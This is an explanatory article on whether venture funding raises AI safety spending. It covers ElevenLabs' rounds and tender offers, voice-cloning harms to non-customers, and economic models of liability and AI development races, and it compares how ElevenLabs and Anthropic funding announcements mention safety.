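# Do funding rounds pay for AI safety? Voice-synthesis companies, large AI labs and the incentives behind safety budgets

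## Voice-synthesis companies, their funding and what counts as safety spending

Speech synthesis is the production of spoken audio by a computer, usually from written text. Voice cloning is a form of speech synthesis in which a model processes a recording of one person and then speaks new sentences in that person's voice. A few young companies sell both as online services and have grown very fast on venture capital, which is money from funds that buy shares in private companies. The best known is ElevenLabs, which Observer (2026) called "the indisputable authority" in AI voice generation.

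Voice-synthesis companies say they take safety seriously, and some have said that part of the money they raise will go to it. The large labs, which develop the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have said the same, but they raise far more. Anthropic's initial public offering alone raised $107.3 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*).

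Outsiders find it hard to check whether money from funding rounds reaches safety work, partly because the terms are ambiguous. A headline about funding may report the cash raised or only the company's valuation, and "safety" may mean a research programme or an audit certificate.

### What voice companies sell, and who bears the harm

Older synthetic voices, such as those of Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, sounded stilted. Newer models adjust tone, pacing and emotion to the meaning of the text. *Eleven v4* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) claims that about 75% of listeners in blind tests preferred the latest ElevenLabs model to its competitors. Staniszewski and Dabkowski founded the company in 2022, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Users can pick a ready-made voice, request a new one by age, gender and accent, or supply a recording to clone. Cloning also makes it possible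 to dub a film into another language in the original actor's voice.

The commercial appeal of synthetic voices is largely their low cost. In *Investing in ElevenLabs*, Li, Kim and Moore (2023) explained that their venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested because developers and artists found it slow and expensive to add good voices to their work. ElevenLabs (2023) listed audiobook authors, game developers and the publisher Storytel among its early customers. Large organisations' share of revenue has since grown, rising from 40% to 55% in the year to September 2026, according to ElevenLabs (2026). Many of them want voice agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation with a caller. The users that ElevenLabs (2026) named include Deutsche Telekom, the payments company Revolut and the Ukrainian government.

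The typical victim of misuse is not a customer of the voice company. *Another AI unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) describes the standard fraud, in which a caller uses a copy of someone's voice to pose as a relative in desperate need of money. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, warned about such calls to grandparents in March 2023. The criminal may well have an account with a voice company, but the grandparent who loses the money and the grandchild whose voice was copied do not. Confino also cites an attack advertisement that used an imitation of Donald Trump's voice, run in July 2023 by a committee with ties to Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign.

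A person can also object to a synthetic voice when no fraud is involved. Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, is suing Google. He alleges that Google trained a product on recordings of him and that its male "podcast host" reproduces his way of speaking. According to The Legal 500's *November 2026 FZLZ Minute* (2026), a California court has let the case go ahead. Greene relies on a law that protects a person's name, voice and likeness from commercial use, which he can invoke without being a customer.

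Most people whose voices a stranger could clone have no contract with a voice company and own no shares in one. The actors Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine are exceptions because they license their voices through ElevenLabs, and McConaughey also owns shares in it. A voice company loses income when dissatisfied customers cancel their subscriptions, but if a scammer uses a cloned voice to defraud a grandparent who isn't a customer, the company loses income only through a court, a regulator or bad publicity. Harm to people other than the company and its customers is called external harm, and it is the main reason to doubt that a voice company will spend enough on safety just by looking after its customers.

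### How funding rounds and tender offers work

In a funding round, a company raises cash by creating new shares and selling them to investors. The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. When ElevenLabs raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion in February 2026, investors bought about 4.5% of the company, if the valuation includes the new cash. Only the $500 million was new money to spend. The valuation matters to the budget because it determines how much of the company the existing owners must give up to raise a given sum. Two years earlier, ElevenLabs had sold roughly 7% to raise $80 million.

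A tender offer is a sale of existing shares, often by employees, and the cash goes to the sellers. ElevenLabs has completed three. The most recent, in September 2026, doubled the company's valuation to $22 billion. According to finanzen.at's *Aktie erst nach 2028?* (2026), the company received none of the proceeds, and the new valuation reflects what private buyers were willing to pay, which the open market has not tested. Companies usually arrange these sales to keep staff, who otherwise hold shares that they cannot easily sell. The Next Web (2026) described them as increasingly common among AI start-ups that want to retain people without listing on a stock exchange. In the first ElevenLabs tender, only staff with more than a year at the company could sell, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation* (2025).

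The $300 million that changed hands in September went to the shareholders who sold, so the company cannot spend it on safety. A tender can still help a safety budget indirectly. The company may be able to pay somewhat lower wages, and a higher share price lets the owners give up less of the company to raise the same amount in the next round.

Venture funds make their return by selling their shares for more than they paid, either to another company or on a stock exchange. The first investors in ElevenLabs bought at a valuation of $9 million (ElevenLabs, 2026). The valuation has since risen more than 2,400-fold, although the share price has risen less because every round added new shares. Investors also get a say in how the company is run. Andreessen Horowitz took a board seat in 2023 and Sequoia Capital took one in 2026. Staniszewski, the chief executive, has named 2028 as a good year to start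 preparing a public listing. Investors will probably judge safety spending by its effect on the price of the company. This doesn't make them hostile to it, and a fund waiting for a listing has some reason to fear a scandal.

The table shows the history of ElevenLabs. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force at a given time. Companies calculate it themselves, and it is not the revenue figure in audited accounts. The letters A to D are the usual labels for successive funding rounds.

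| Date | Transaction | New cash for the company | Valuation | ARR | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (announced January 2023) | First round | $2M | $9M | – | 5 |
| June 2023 | Series A | $19M | about $100M | – | – |
| January 2024 | Series B | $80M | $1.1B | – | 40 |
| January 2025 | Series C | $180M | $3.3B | about $100M (late 2024) | 120 |
| September 2025 | Tender offer of $100M | none | $6.6B | over $200M | over 330 |
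| February 2026 | Series D | $500M | $11B | over $330M (end of 2025) | – |
| May 2026 | Further investors join Series D; tender offer of $100M | over $50M | – | over $500M | 530 |
| September 2026 | Tender offer of $300M | none | $22B | $600M | over 800 |
| November 2026 | Early talks about a round in early 2027 | none so far | $33B | $700M | – |

Most of these numbers come from the company's announcements, including ElevenLabs (2023) for the first round, ElevenLabs' *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation*, and ElevenLabs (2026) for May 2026. The Series A valuation is an estimate by the database PitchBook, which Confino cited. Staniszewski gave the Series B valuation to Bloomberg, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Raises $80 Million for AI Voice Cloning Projects*. The late-2024 date for $100 million of ARR follows from his remark in Dina (2026), *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m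 revenue and the AI labs*, that the company took about 20 months from early 2023 to reach it. The November figures are the least well supported, because Stanciuc took them from a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed people (a single person for the ARR), and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

Even the company's own figures vary. In January 2024 ElevenLabs put its staff at 40, but a year later ElevenLabs (2025) said it had grown "from 30 to 120 employees in the past year". It gave its ARR for the end of 2025 as over $330 million in February 2026 and as $350 million in May. These differences matter little to an investor, but anyone calculating the share of staff who do safety work in a given year may be using a headcount that is off by a quarter.

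The rounds add up to a little over $830 million in cash, about 4% of the $22 billion valuation. The rest reflects what buyers think the company will earn. The valuation is also rising faster than sales, from about 33 times annual recurring revenue (ARR) in February 2026 to about 47 times at the price under discussion in November. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, was valued at about 29 times ARR in January 2026.

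ElevenLabs' specialist rivals include Hume, WaveForms and PlayAI, and Meta bought the last two in 2025. Larger companies also compete with it. OpenAI sells voice models, and Google has released Gemini 4 Live, which UA.News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Live with 0.39-second latency* reported has very short response times. ElevenLabs has made acquisitions too, including the Japanese speech laboratory Kotoba in November 2026, according to DoNews' *ElevenLabs* page. Acquisitions make it harder to compare safety spending with funding. Once Meta owns PlayAI, whatever PlayAI's staff spend on consent checks becomes part of Meta's accounts, and PlayAI has no further rounds to compare it with. ElevenLabs is easier to study because it is still independent and has announced each round.

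### Three kinds of safety spending

Safety spending here means the sum of what a company spends on safety research, safeguards and compliance.

Safety research produces new knowledge about how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. For a voice company, the obvious example is research on telling synthetic speech from human speech. In June 2023 ElevenLabs released its AI Speech Classifier, which lets anyone upload a clip and check whether ElevenLabs software made it. In January 2024 the company said it would extend the tool to other companies' models, which looks harder because it does not control how those models work.

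Safeguards are protections built into a product. ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where people earn money from clones of their own voices. Before offering a clone there, a user must read a given text aloud within a time limit, so that the company can check the live voice against the recordings behind the clone. Staff then approve the voice by hand. ElevenLabs also says that automated systems scan what users generate and that moderators review whatever the systems flag.

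Compliance is the work a company does to meet laws, contracts, audits and insurance conditions. ElevenLabs has advertised a job on its Safety team designing policies "aligned with global regulations". It also sells separate versions of its voice agents to banks and healthcare providers, whose standards differ.

Research, safeguards and products can overlap. The ElevenLabs classifier was research while engineers were developing it and became a safeguard when the company put it online. A newer ElevenLabs tool, mentioned by finanzen.at, is meant to recognise whether a human or an AI is speaking during a phone call. It could reasonably count as a safeguard or as another product.

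The kinds of safety spending are still worth distinguishing because they protect different people. Work that satisfies a bank's auditors protects the bank and its customers, but may do nothing for a woman whose voice a criminal clones to deceive her mother. As a company sells more to banks and insurers, its compliance spending rises almost automatically. Its total safety spending can therefore grow a great deal while its spending to reduce external harm stays the same.

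### Four ways to measure it

Money is the most direct measure. For a voice company, it would include moderators' wages and the cost of running scanning software, but an outsider needs detailed accounts to see either. A second measure is compute, or processing time on specialised chips. One could compare the chip-hours used to train the Speech Classifier with those used to train Eleven v4. Compute is a tolerable measure of research but a poor measure of moderation, which takes mostly human time.

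Counting safety staff is difficult because the same teams can also handle security. Marco Mancini leads the Security and AI Safety teams at ElevenLabs, and his profile on the company's site, *Marco Mancini*, lists their work as AI safety, security engineering, compliance, and detection and response. A headcount of those teams would combine engineers who keep intruders out of the company's servers with those who stop users from cloning strangers' voices.

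The last measure is output, such as papers and released tools. It is the easiest for outsiders to collect but the least closely tied to spending, because the classifier counts as one tool whether three people built it in a month or thirty people built it in a year.

Any of the four can be expressed as a safety share, which is safety spending as a fraction of a stated total. If a hypothetical company goes from 4 safety staff out of 40 to 40 out of 800, its safety staff grows tenfold but its safety share falls from 10% to 5%. A press office would cite the growth, while a critic would cite the smaller share.

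### What would show that a round paid for safety

Showing that a funding round increased safety spending requires the amounts spent before and after the round, and a reason to think that spending would not have risen anyway, which is the hardest part to establish. Suppose ElevenLabs had 5 moderators before its Series C in January 2025 and 15 a year later (these moderator numbers are again invented). Over roughly the same period, its annual recurring revenue went from about $100 million to over $330 million, and its total staff nearly tripled in the first eight months. More users generate more audio to check, so the company might have hired the same ten people out of its sales income without the round.

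A few kinds of evidence could help show whether a funding round paid for safety work. ElevenLabs could be compared with a similar company that did not raise money, but no close match exists. Budgets drawn up before the round would be better evidence, since they record what managers intended to spend without it, but companies seldom publish them. Timing helps a little, and it can also count against the claim that a round paid for a particular tool. ElevenLabs launched the Speech Classifier on the day it announced its Series A, so most of the work on the tool was probably done before the new money could have paid for it.

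Pledges about new money are also weak evidence because money is fungible, meaning that it is interchangeable within a budget. A company might already plan to spend $10 million a year on safety out of its sales income, then raise $100 million and promise $5 million of it to safety. It could spend that $5 million as promised and move $5 million of sales income from safety to marketing. Safety spending would still be $10 million, even though an auditor who traced the investors' money would find that the company had kept its promise.

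A safety pledge changes something only if it exceeds what the company would have spent anyway, and outsiders rarely know that figure. ElevenLabs listed safety among the uses of its Series B and Series C money but gave no amount. At the time of the Series C, its annualized revenue was already more than half the size of the round. By May 2026, its annual recurring revenue (ARR) was about as large as its Series D. As a company's revenue grows, it can move money between uses more easily, so the stated purpose of any one round means less.

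A promise about a company's total safety effort is harder to satisfy by moving money. A voice company that promised to keep at least 8% of its staff on safeguards until a given date could not meet the target by relabelling investors' cash, although it could still relabel other employees as safety staff. An investor could also make funding conditional on a stated level of safety spending and check compliance each year. Vaguer pledges may have some effect as well, since employees and journalists can quote them when the company cuts a team.

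## What economic models predict about safety spending

Money is interchangeable within a budget, so a company's safety spending depends mostly on how much its managers want to spend. Economists study such choices with models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions where each decision-maker picks whatever costs least or pays most. The models leave out a great deal, and most of their numbers are invented or rest on someone's judgment. They are still useful for working out whether, and in which direction, a company's cash, legal exposure, customers or rivals should change its safety spending.

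### One company without rivals

Suppose a company's product would cause harm worth H a year if the company did no safety work. The company bears a share b of that harm through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and other people bear the rest. If the company spends s on safety, the harm shrinks to H·exp(−s/k), where exp is the exponential function and k measures how expensive safety is. Halving the remaining harm always costs about 0.69k. Each halving removes less harm than the one before, so returns diminish. The company picks the s that minimises its total cost:

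s + b·H·exp(−s/k)

One more dollar of safety spending adds a dollar to the first term and takes (bH/k)·exp(−s/k) off the second. The company keeps spending as long as the saving is larger than the dollar, and stops when the two are equal:

(bH/k)·exp(−s/k) = 1

Multiplying both sides by exp(s/k) gives exp(s/k) = bH/k, and taking natural logarithms gives

s = k·ln(bH/k)

If bH is smaller than k, the logarithm is negative. Even the first dollar then saves the company less than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

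The table works this out for invented figures in millions of dollars, with k = 10.

| Share of harm the company bears (b) | Harm without safety work (H) | Safety spending (s) | Harm that remains | Spending plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 6.9 | 50 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 17.9 | 50 | 67.9 |

A company that bore all the harm would spend $23.0 million. At b = 0.2, it would spend only enough to halve the harm, although a further $16.1 million would prevent another $40 million of harm in total. At b = 0.1, it would spend nothing. The gap between the first row and the others arises because some of the harm falls on people outside the company. For a voice company, b is probably low for fraud against strangers, because they have no subscription to cancel.

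### Where cash enters

The formula has no term for cash, so a company that wants to spend $6.9 million on safety and has the money will spend that amount whether it then raises $80 million or $500 million. A funding round can still matter if the company has only $4 million to spare, because it lets the company increase its safety spending to $6.9 million, but no further. The company may also use the new money to win more users, which raises H.

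New money can also raise b. A company with total assets of $2 million cannot lose more than $2 million in court, however much harm it does. In the example with b = 0.2 and H = 100, it would face $20 million of claims that it could not pay in full, and it would do best to spend nothing on safety. After raising $80 million, it could lose the full $20 million and would spend $6.9 million on safety. A funding round can therefore increase a young company's safety spending by giving it more to lose. This effect fades once the company can pay any claim it is likely to face.

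### Growth and the safety share

In the last row of the table, H has tripled to 300 and spending has risen by a factor of about 2.6, from $6.9 million to $17.9 million. The remaining harm is still $50 million. If revenue also tripled, from $100 million to $300 million, the safety share of revenue fell from 6.9% to 6.0%.

Whether the share falls immediately depends on the company's starting point. With the same figures, and revenue growing in step with H, the share for a company small enough to start from zero rises to a peak of about 7.4% when revenue reaches $136 million, then declines.

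This result also depends on k staying constant. That seems reasonable for research, since a tool that detects cloned voices costs about as much to develop for one million users as for ten million. It is less reasonable for human moderation, where ten times as much audio needs roughly ten times as many checks. If k tripled along with H, spending would also triple, to $20.8 million, and the share would stay at 6.9%. Growth should therefore reduce the share of revenue spent on safety research more than the share spent on moderators.

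### What makes a company bear more of the harm

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual sources of pressure on a company to make safe products. It argues that all three are weaker for AI than for older industries.

Market forces work when customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Buyers of AI systems mostly cannot tell, and developers also find failures hard to predict. Under the formula, a company that wrongly believes H to be 50 instead of 100 would, at b = 0.2, spend nothing instead of $6.9 million. Market forces also do little for people who are not buyers. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other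 drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

Liability can cover such bystanders, because a court can make a company pay for harm to someone who never dealt with it. It works badly when the harm is spread thinly or has many causes, like the loss of trust in online sources that Askell and colleagues mention, for which no single company could be held liable. A very large harm may also exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, as in the $2 million example. With voice cloning, it is also hard to prove whose software made a recording. ElevenLabs built the Speech Classifier, which would help a victim trace a fraud to the company, even though a company that cared only about its legal costs would have some reason not to build such a tool.

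Regulation can raise b through fines or set s directly. A rule that every voice company must check consent before cloning makes a company with b = 0.1 pay for the check, even though it would otherwise spend nothing. But regulators need to understand the technology to set the right rule, and a company can move to a country with looser rules.

Microsoft has asked for regulation of its own facial recognition products. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the low return on safeguards. A company may want to prevent misuse but find that a safeguard costs more than it brings in, unless its competitors have to pay for one too.

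### Races between developers

A company that takes time over safety may lose its place in the market to rivals, even if the safety work itself is cheap. The standard model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

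In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. Against that, the team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, a loss of ε/n. No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

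s = μ/(e·n)

or at total safety if that number exceeds 1. Take maximum enmity and μ = 2, which means that the luck of the draw can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution. Two teams then choose total safety. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls by half, the chance with five teams drops to 20%.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own and 42% when each knows everyone's. A team that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that learns it is weak takes more risks. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it has the opposite effect if teams know only their own capability and μ is large. At μ = 10, the chance is about 0.5% with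 five teams against 1.3% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Every team in this model loses everything in a disaster, so none of them is passing the harm to outsiders, yet they still cut safety. Liability alone would not fix that, because it could not add to their losses.

The model fits a contest among large labs for a decisive lead better than it fits the market for synthetic voices, where several companies sell at once and a company in second place still makes money. Askell and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third. They also allow for companies competing to stay ahead indefinitely. Competition can still erode safety under these conditions, because if one company saves time by testing less, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to test less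 too.

Askell and colleagues describe safety spending as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but each does better by cutting corners. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two companies get 8 each if both are careful and 3 each if both cut corners, while a company that cuts corners alone gets 10 and leaves its careful rival with 1. Cutting corners then brings 2 more whatever the other company does. If customers punish a company for being less safe than its competitor, so that cutting corners alone brings 6 instead of 10, being careful becomes the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. In the original game, a fine of 3 for cutting corners would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation are trust, large gains from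 mutual care, small losses from being careful alone, small gains from cheating and large losses when everyone cheats.

Competition does not erode safety in every industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that law, regulation and customers already penalize them for failures. They also concede that being first may be worth little in AI, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can even cause too little deployment, because each firm waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. They find that rushed deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike.

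People in a laboratory seem to respond to rivals roughly as the race models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants reacted to what their opponent had just done, and that those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experimenters attribute this to competition and not just to a taste for risk. Participants in a game are very different from a company's board, so the result supports the models' assumption about motives but is only weak evidence about safety budgets.

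### How much the race matters in the 2026 models

Newer models are meant to estimate the size of these effects for the large labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs moving through what he calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

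Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and this third corresponds to b in the earlier formula. Under a single rule binding all three, the labs would keep delaying as long as another month lowered the hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from waiting. A lab deciding alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points: 0.25 to offset that loss, 0.50 because it ignores two-thirds of the danger, and 7.5 because of the prize.

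In Gan's baseline, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. With three labs, it is 49% if being early matters half as much to who wins.

These are scenario figures. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. He also held the share of compute for safety at 5%, so the model cannot show whether rivalry lowers that share. It does show that a higher share may achieve less than one would expect. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25% on every lab, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, taking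 it from customers, and the chance of catastrophe only falls to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

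Money matters most directly in this model. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the same critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each has room to pursue safety alongside capability. In a crowded race, extra resources increase the risk. The economists also find that if a firm can credibly promise to go slower, its rivals should slow down too. Gan's result for restraint by one lab is less hopeful. In his baseline, rivals barely react to a small slowdown and respond only partly to a large one.

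Firms might stop racing even without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that share a risk of disaster. Gan reports that, in their model, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to keep. If the model is right, rivals would restrain one another only once both believed the danger was large.

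### Where extra safety compute would come from

A large lab that raises billions of dollars cannot immediately turn the money into safety compute, because labs order most of their chips years ahead. In the meantime, extra compute for safety has to be taken from customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares what a lab gives up by drawing on each source. It uses the same takeoff period and starting split, with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

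In this model, a regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The regulator can deprive customers of only about two months' worth of the service they would normally receive during the takeoff period, and can delay each stage of progress by at most 12 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. It has diminishing returns, and half of the baseline learning happens without any dedicated compute, so doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

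Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their service now but causes no delay. Taking it from capability research doesn't affect customers at first, and it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. At the starting point for Gan's comparison, a unit of safety compute taken from research therefore removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when compute that research no longer needs could go to customers. If customers would then use more than 63.5% of all compute, they would lose so much service from the delay that it is better to take the safety compute from them. Below 63.5%, some should also come from research.

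When customers are paying, a constant safety share of compute can rise to 14.8% without exceeding the limit on lost service, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Using most of the extra compute early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage. The best schedule Gan tested gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and returns its share to 5% by the halfway point. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

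In Gan's model, whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends heavily on the assumptions. It should come from capability research whenever research already takes more than 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 filing that all uses other than paying customers took at least 73%, though that figure includes free users and some safety work. The compute should also come from capability research if customers care little about the last units of service, or if the regulator allows a much larger loss of service. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the compute should come from customers even when they could not use the freed compute later.

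The model covers one lab that obeys a regulator and has no aims of its own, so it describes a good allocation but doesn't predict what a lab would choose. Its risk figures come from the same worked example as the racing model. In that example, the risk falls from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and set the productivity of safety research to match. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and that he checked the output himself.

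### Reasons to expect more safety spending

In all of the models so far, safety takes a company's money or time. There is a good case that it often pays for itself, and each version of that case changes a particular assumption in the models.

Customers may pay for reliable products, and Askell and colleagues cite a long line of work in law and economics on this point. Buyers who can judge safety will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it, and a firm that expects to deal with the same buyers for years has reason to invest in safety. The first formula assumes that a dollar spent on safety brings back nothing except avoided harm. If every dollar also brings back 50 cents in extra sales, the company behaves as if safety cost half as much. Its preferred spending becomes k·ln(2bH/k), the same as if its share of the harm had doubled. At b = 0.1 and H = 100, it would spend $6.9 million instead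 of nothing.

Some safety work also makes products better. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety always lowers a team's score. If cutting safety raised the score by only half as much, teams in the simplest version would choose twice the safety level, up to the maximum of 1. If safety raised the score, there would be no dilemma. In Gan's funding model, safety work that also advances capability delays progress less and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew this would buy more of it. But such work also brings the next, more dangerous capabilities sooner.

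If a company has a reputation worth protecting, b is higher, because a scandal about a cloned voice can drive away customers who were never harmed. This effect should strengthen as the company grows and has more to lose, and it gives outsiders some indirect influence over the company. Askell and colleagues caution that the evidence on how much safety failures damage reputations is mixed.

Speed may also be worth less than the race models assume. Gan's risk figure falls from 75% to 49% when the contest is half as decisive, and the firms in Choi and colleagues' model sometimes wait for others to go first. The people who run and work for AI companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat profit-seeking as a worst case and say they don't find it plausible as a full description. A founder who cares about harm to strangers acts as if b were larger than the law makes it.

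The claim that customers pay for safety is the best supported of these, but also the easiest to overstate. Customers pay for safety they can see and that protects them, as banks do when they buy voice agents. Insurers and large business buyers can broaden the range of harms a company has to consider, but they too are concerned first with their own losses. The return on safety spending is therefore likely to be high for compliance and low for safeguards that reduce harm to third parties.

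### Four predictions

In economic models, cash alone should have little effect on safety spending. If it did matter, safety spending would jump after a funding round by more than the growth in users and revenue could explain. There are two exceptions. One is a young company that, before the round, couldn't afford the safety work it wanted or had too little to lose to want it. The other is a lab in a race with few competitors, where Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect extra resources to help.

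Liability and demanding customers should raise safety spending, and the increases should follow lawsuits, new laws and large contracts more closely than they follow funding rounds. The money should also go where the pressure comes from. For example, a company whose main new pressure is business contracts would expand compliance well before it expanded protection for people outside its customer base.

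Competition from close rivals should reduce a company's safety spending, or at least the time it gives to safety before a release. The effect should be stronger among large labs than among voice companies, because the labs believe a lead could be decisive. This prediction is the hardest to test. Rivals tend to be closest when a market is growing fast, which also increases the harm to be prevented, and Choi and colleagues give a reason some firms would slow down.

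The amount a company spends on safety can rise while the safety share falls, even if its attitude to safety has not changed, as in the worked example. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and a rising amount is weak evidence of a new commitment.

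## What funding announcements promise

Economic models suggest that a funding round rarely changes how much a company wants to spend on safety. Companies sometimes imply otherwise in the press release announcing a round, which usually explains what the new money is for. These press releases are public, so anyone can compare them to see when companies list safety among the uses. They are also marketing, written for customers, recruits and future investors, and no auditor checks whether the company spent the money as it said it would.

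### ElevenLabs from 2023 to 2026

In its first announcement, in January 2023, ElevenLabs said its $2 million would pay for research on automatic dubbing. It also advertised a model that could clone a voice from a five-second sample and did not mention misuse.

Five months later, ElevenLabs announced its $19 million Series A together with the Speech Classifier, which it called a "cornerstone" of its commitment to safe media. The money was for a research hub for voice AI and products for publishing, gaming, entertainment and conversation. The company did not claim that investors were paying for detection, though someone reading quickly could conclude that they were.

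ElevenLabs first listed safety among the uses of its funding in January 2024, when it said it would put the $80 million into research, infrastructure, products for particular industries and "enhancing safety measures to ensure responsible and ethical development of AI technology". A year later, it gave three purposes for its $180 million, the last of which was "strengthening AI safety". It did not say either time how much would go to safety or how many people it would hire for the work.

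ElevenLabs stopped mentioning safety in its funding announcements in February 2026, when it raised $500 million, more than in all its earlier rounds combined. It said the money would go to its voice-agent platform, to research on emotional conversation, dubbing and "audio general intelligence", and to expansion in 14 cities. In May, when more investors joined the round, it added image and video generation to the list and again left safety out. The two rounds in which it mentioned safety brought in $260 million, a little under a third of all the cash it has raised.

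The tender offers brought the company no cash, so it had no uses for the money to list. The September 2026 announcement did mention safeguards, as one of the things that differ between the industries buying the company's agents (ElevenLabs, 2026).

### Anthropic's rounds and its prospectus

Anthropic initially gave safety as its reason for raising money. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), the stated purpose of its $124 million round in 2021 was to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. The $580 million it raised in April 2022 was for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models.

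When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, safety research was one of four stated uses for the money. SVDaily's *Anthropic Valued at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025) lists next-generation AI systems, more compute, deeper research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment, and international expansion. The third item is the safety research. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model that produce its answers, and alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

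A less prominent place in the list doesn't necessarily mean less money. If Anthropic put only 4% of the 2025 round into this research, that would be $140 million, more than the entire 2021 round. The announcement included no percentage, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

| Announcement | New cash | Stated uses | Safety among the uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, January 2023 | $2M | Research on AI dubbing | No |
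| ElevenLabs, June 2023 | $19M | Voice research; products for particular industries | No, but it launched a detection tool the same day |
| ElevenLabs, January 2024 | $80M | Research; infrastructure; products for particular industries; safety measures | Yes, no amount |
| ElevenLabs, January 2025 | $180M | Research on expressive voices; tools for developers and businesses; AI safety | Yes, no amount |
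| ElevenLabs, February 2026 | $500M | Voice agents; research; international expansion | No |
| ElevenLabs, May 2026 | over $50M | Research; creative and agent platforms; international expansion | No |
| Anthropic, May 2021 | $124M | AI systems that people can better understand and control | Yes, as the whole purpose |
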